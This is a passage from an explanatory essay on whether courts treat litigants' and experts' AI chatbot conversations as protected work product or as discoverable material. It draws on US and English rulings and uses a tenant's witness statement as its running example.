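In March, a magistrate judge in Colorado considered a narrower request in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). Archie Morgan was suing V2X for discrimination without a lawyer, and the company wanted to know which AI tool he was using, in case he had uploaded its confidential documents. The judge held that work-product protection could apply to Morgan's AI use. In federal civil cases, that protection covers material prepared by a party, not just by a lawyer, and courts had already applied it to self-represented litigants' diaries and notes.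 The judge compared AI chats to emails, which people can reasonably expect to be private even though a company stores them.

Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential documents, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy. The judge also barred both sides from putting such documents into an AI tool unless a contract prohibited the provider from training on them and required it to delete them on request. She accepted that this ruled out most free or cheap tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

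| Question | *Heppner* | *Warner* | *Morgan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user have a lawyer? | Yes, but the lawyer did not direct the AI use | No | No |
| Did sharing material with the AI provider remove protection? | It defeated the claim to privilege | No | No, but the order restricted uploads of confidential documents |
| Did a lawyer have to prepare or request the material? | Yes | No | No |
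| Were the chats protected? | No | Yes | Yes, but Morgan had to name the tool |

Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate. But the judges also seem to disagree about what work-product protection is for. Rakoff thought it existed to protect lawyers' thinking, and rejected an earlier civil ruling that had applied it more widely. Taken literally, his view would give little protection to someone without a lawyer, though he did not have to decide such a case.

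### Rulings since then

According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, courts issued at least eight opinions on AI chats in about four months, and no appeals court had reviewed any of them when the firm wrote. Heppner may still appeal, but federal defendants normally have to wait until after sentencing. A jury convicted him in May, according to Eslinger's *Ex-Beneficient CEO Convicted In $150M Shell Co. Fraud* (2026), and he was still awaiting sentencing in late October, according to Kelly's *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (2026).

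Baker Donelson thinks the important distinction is whether the AI user is also the advocate, not whether the case is civil or criminal. A Massachusetts business case supports this. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* describes how Earl Wade Shealy, who had a lawyer for the disputed deal, asked his romantic partner to have ChatGPT draft a letter about it. Neither consulted a lawyer about this, and the judge refused to protect the result. The judge wrote that "AI is a tool not a person", meaning that it has no opinions or legal theories for the law to protect. Patti had used almost the same words to reach the opposite conclusion, but meant that telling a tool something does not disclose it to an opponent.

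That ruling could cause trouble for people who have some legal help but do most of the work themselves. A tenant might see a free lawyer once and then draft a statement with ChatGPT, or ask a daughter to type the prompts because the tenant's English is poor. It is unclear whether a court would treat that tenant like Morgan or like Shealy.

The request closest to testimony came in a New York state case, *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026). The judge considered a subpoena to OpenAI for the prompts and outputs that John Recchio, who had no lawyer, had used to draft documents including "sworn statements". She found *Morgan* persuasive and cancelled the whole subpoena, but did not discuss whether sworn statements need different treatment from legal arguments.

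New York's protection has limits, as Fischer explains. It covers only material prepared solely in anticipation of litigation, so it might not cover a tenant's early question to a chatbot about what to do with a leaking ceiling. An opponent can also overcome it by showing that they substantially need the material and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship. If the words "early March" survive only in the tenant's chat, the landlord would have a fairly good argument for seeing that part.

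Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) warns that litigants who rely on AI output in a filing may give up protection for the prompts behind it. If courts applied that to witness statements, a tenant who filed an AI-drafted statement could lose protection for the chat that produced it. The law firm also says that people with a duty to preserve evidence must keep relevant chats. Deleting an embarrassing chat could therefore harm a litigant more than its contents would.

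### England and private family cases

English courts have their own privilege rules, so the American rulings do not directly help an English litigant. Copeman (2026), in *US Courts Find Privilege Applies To Use Of Public AI Tools*, contrasts those rulings with an observation by the UK's Upper Tribunal that uploading confidential documents to a public AI tool breached client confidentiality and waived privilege. English law can protect confidential communications made mainly for litigation, but on the tribunal's view that protection would be harder to claim for a chat with a public assistant. The observation concerned clients' documents, so it does not settle how a court would treat a litigant's own account of events. *R v FGD* does not settle this either, because the recorded AI coaching was of a witness in a criminal trial, not a party preparing a civil case.

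Parents also risk contempt of court if they share information from a private case about children. The Family Procedure Rules for England and Wales let a parent share such information with another person when this is necessary to get advice or support through a confidential discussion. It is uncertain whether a chatbot would qualify, because it may not count as a person, and if the parent is instead sharing the information with the company behind it, the discussion may not be confidential.

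Some American judges have other reasons to keep case documents out of public AI tools. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, according to Baker Donelson, the court barred parties from putting even non-confidential discovery documents into open AI tools, partly because nobody could retrieve them once a model had trained on them. The same problem would be more serious for a child's medical report.

A parent can safely ask how to format an affidavit, but asking which dates are missing from their account of events usually means entering that account. Removing names helps but does not necessarily make the information safe to share. A tool with suitable confidentiality terms would be safer, if the parent can afford one.

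### The case for private preparation

People without lawyers may not know that the other side could ask for their AI chats. Vyas describes how this could happen in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*. The opposing lawyer asks during a deposition whether the litigant has used ChatGPT. The litigant says yes, and the lawyer sends a formal request for the conversations. The litigant then has 30 days to object, and has to know to object on work product grounds.

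Vyas argues that courts should give self-represented litigants the stronger protection that federal rules give to lawyers' opinions and legal theories, and extend it to the assistant's replies. If a chat still reached the other side, a judge could exclude it from evidence as unfairly prejudicial. Vyas considers this more practical than extending privilege to AI.

Fairness is the best argument for protecting these conversations from disclosure. A landlord can ask a lawyer in private, "What's the weakest part of my case?" Without protection, a tenant who asks an assistant the same question would be giving the landlord material for cross-examination. Fear of disclosure could also make honest tenants hide their doubts from the assistant. A tenant who is afraid to type "I'm not sure about the date" is more likely to get a statement that sounds too certain.

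### The case for disclosure

Conversations with a lawyer are also private, but lawyers have gatekeeping duties that AI assistants lack. Rakoff cites the argument that privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a licensed professional whom a regulator can discipline. If courts protect AI chats about testimony, litigants get the same privacy as a lawyer's client without anyone bound by those duties.

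*Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, also agrees with *Heppner*. As its title suggests, an assistant is something a person converses with, so chats differ from the diaries and notes that American courts already protect. Unlike a diary, an assistant can suggest 3 March to the tenant.

Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a case about a fatal explosion in Houston. 3M, one of the companies blamed for the explosion, hired an engineer as an expert witness. During his deposition, he produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, which included the request "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later put 30% of the fault on 3M in a $61.5 million verdict. Other evidence may explain that result, but the request gave the jury a good reason to doubt that the expert was impartial.

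Experts usually have to disclose more than parties do, because courts need to know how the experts reached their opinions. But a judge could learn just as much from a tenant's request to "make me sound certain it was 3 March". Disclosure would work less well against careful liars, who can keep their real intentions out of the chat. It would mainly expose people who confided in the assistant, many of whom would be honest.

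### Disclosing only what shaped the facts

Courts can order disclosure of part of an AI chat and keep the rest private. National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book* describes how a federal judge in Nevada did this in September with an expert's 40-page ChatGPT log. The expert had to produce AI-written summaries of court decisions because he had considered them in forming his opinions. He did not have to produce his prompts, draft report text or preparation for deposition questions.

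Other judges have ruled differently. Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) contrasts the Nevada ruling with a Connecticut magistrate judge's order that an expert produce her prompts. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported that a district judge had treated the prompts that an expert's team used to select documents as part of the basis for the expert's opinions.

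Both the prompts and the replies matter for testimony. A judge could order the tenant to disclose the message to the sister, the timeline entry that misstated it, and the request for a more convincing statement, which together would show how "early March" became "3 March". The tenant's questions about the law and the weak points of the case would stay private.

Rehearsal is harder to divide into private parts and parts the other side can see. The assistant's practice questions may reveal what the tenant is worried about, and its suggested answers may become the tenant's testimony. But an answer such as "Because it was two days after I paid my rent" makes little sense without the question. Under the Nevada ruling, all of this would stay private if the witness were an expert, but a party's practised answers can change the facts the judge hears.

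Someone also has to decide which parts of a chat to disclose. In a Texas business case, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the judge read the ChatGPT conversations privately and protected most of them from disclosure, according to Baker Donelson. Few housing judges would have time to do this in every case.

Protecting chats unless the other side gives a good reason for seeing them would reduce that work. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) describes a November order in a Connecticut case that protects AI prompts and outputs but lets the court order disclosure for good cause. Both sides had agreed to the order, so the court did not have to rule on a dispute over the principle. In a tenant's case, a good reason might be an exact date that appears in the final statement but in none of the tenant's earlier messages. A general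 suspicion of AI use would not be enough.

This seems the fairest of these approaches because it would keep most preparation private while letting the landlord investigate a disputed fact. The tenant might also choose to show their first message to the assistant, in which they wrote "early March", but the landlord might then ask to see the rest of the conversation.
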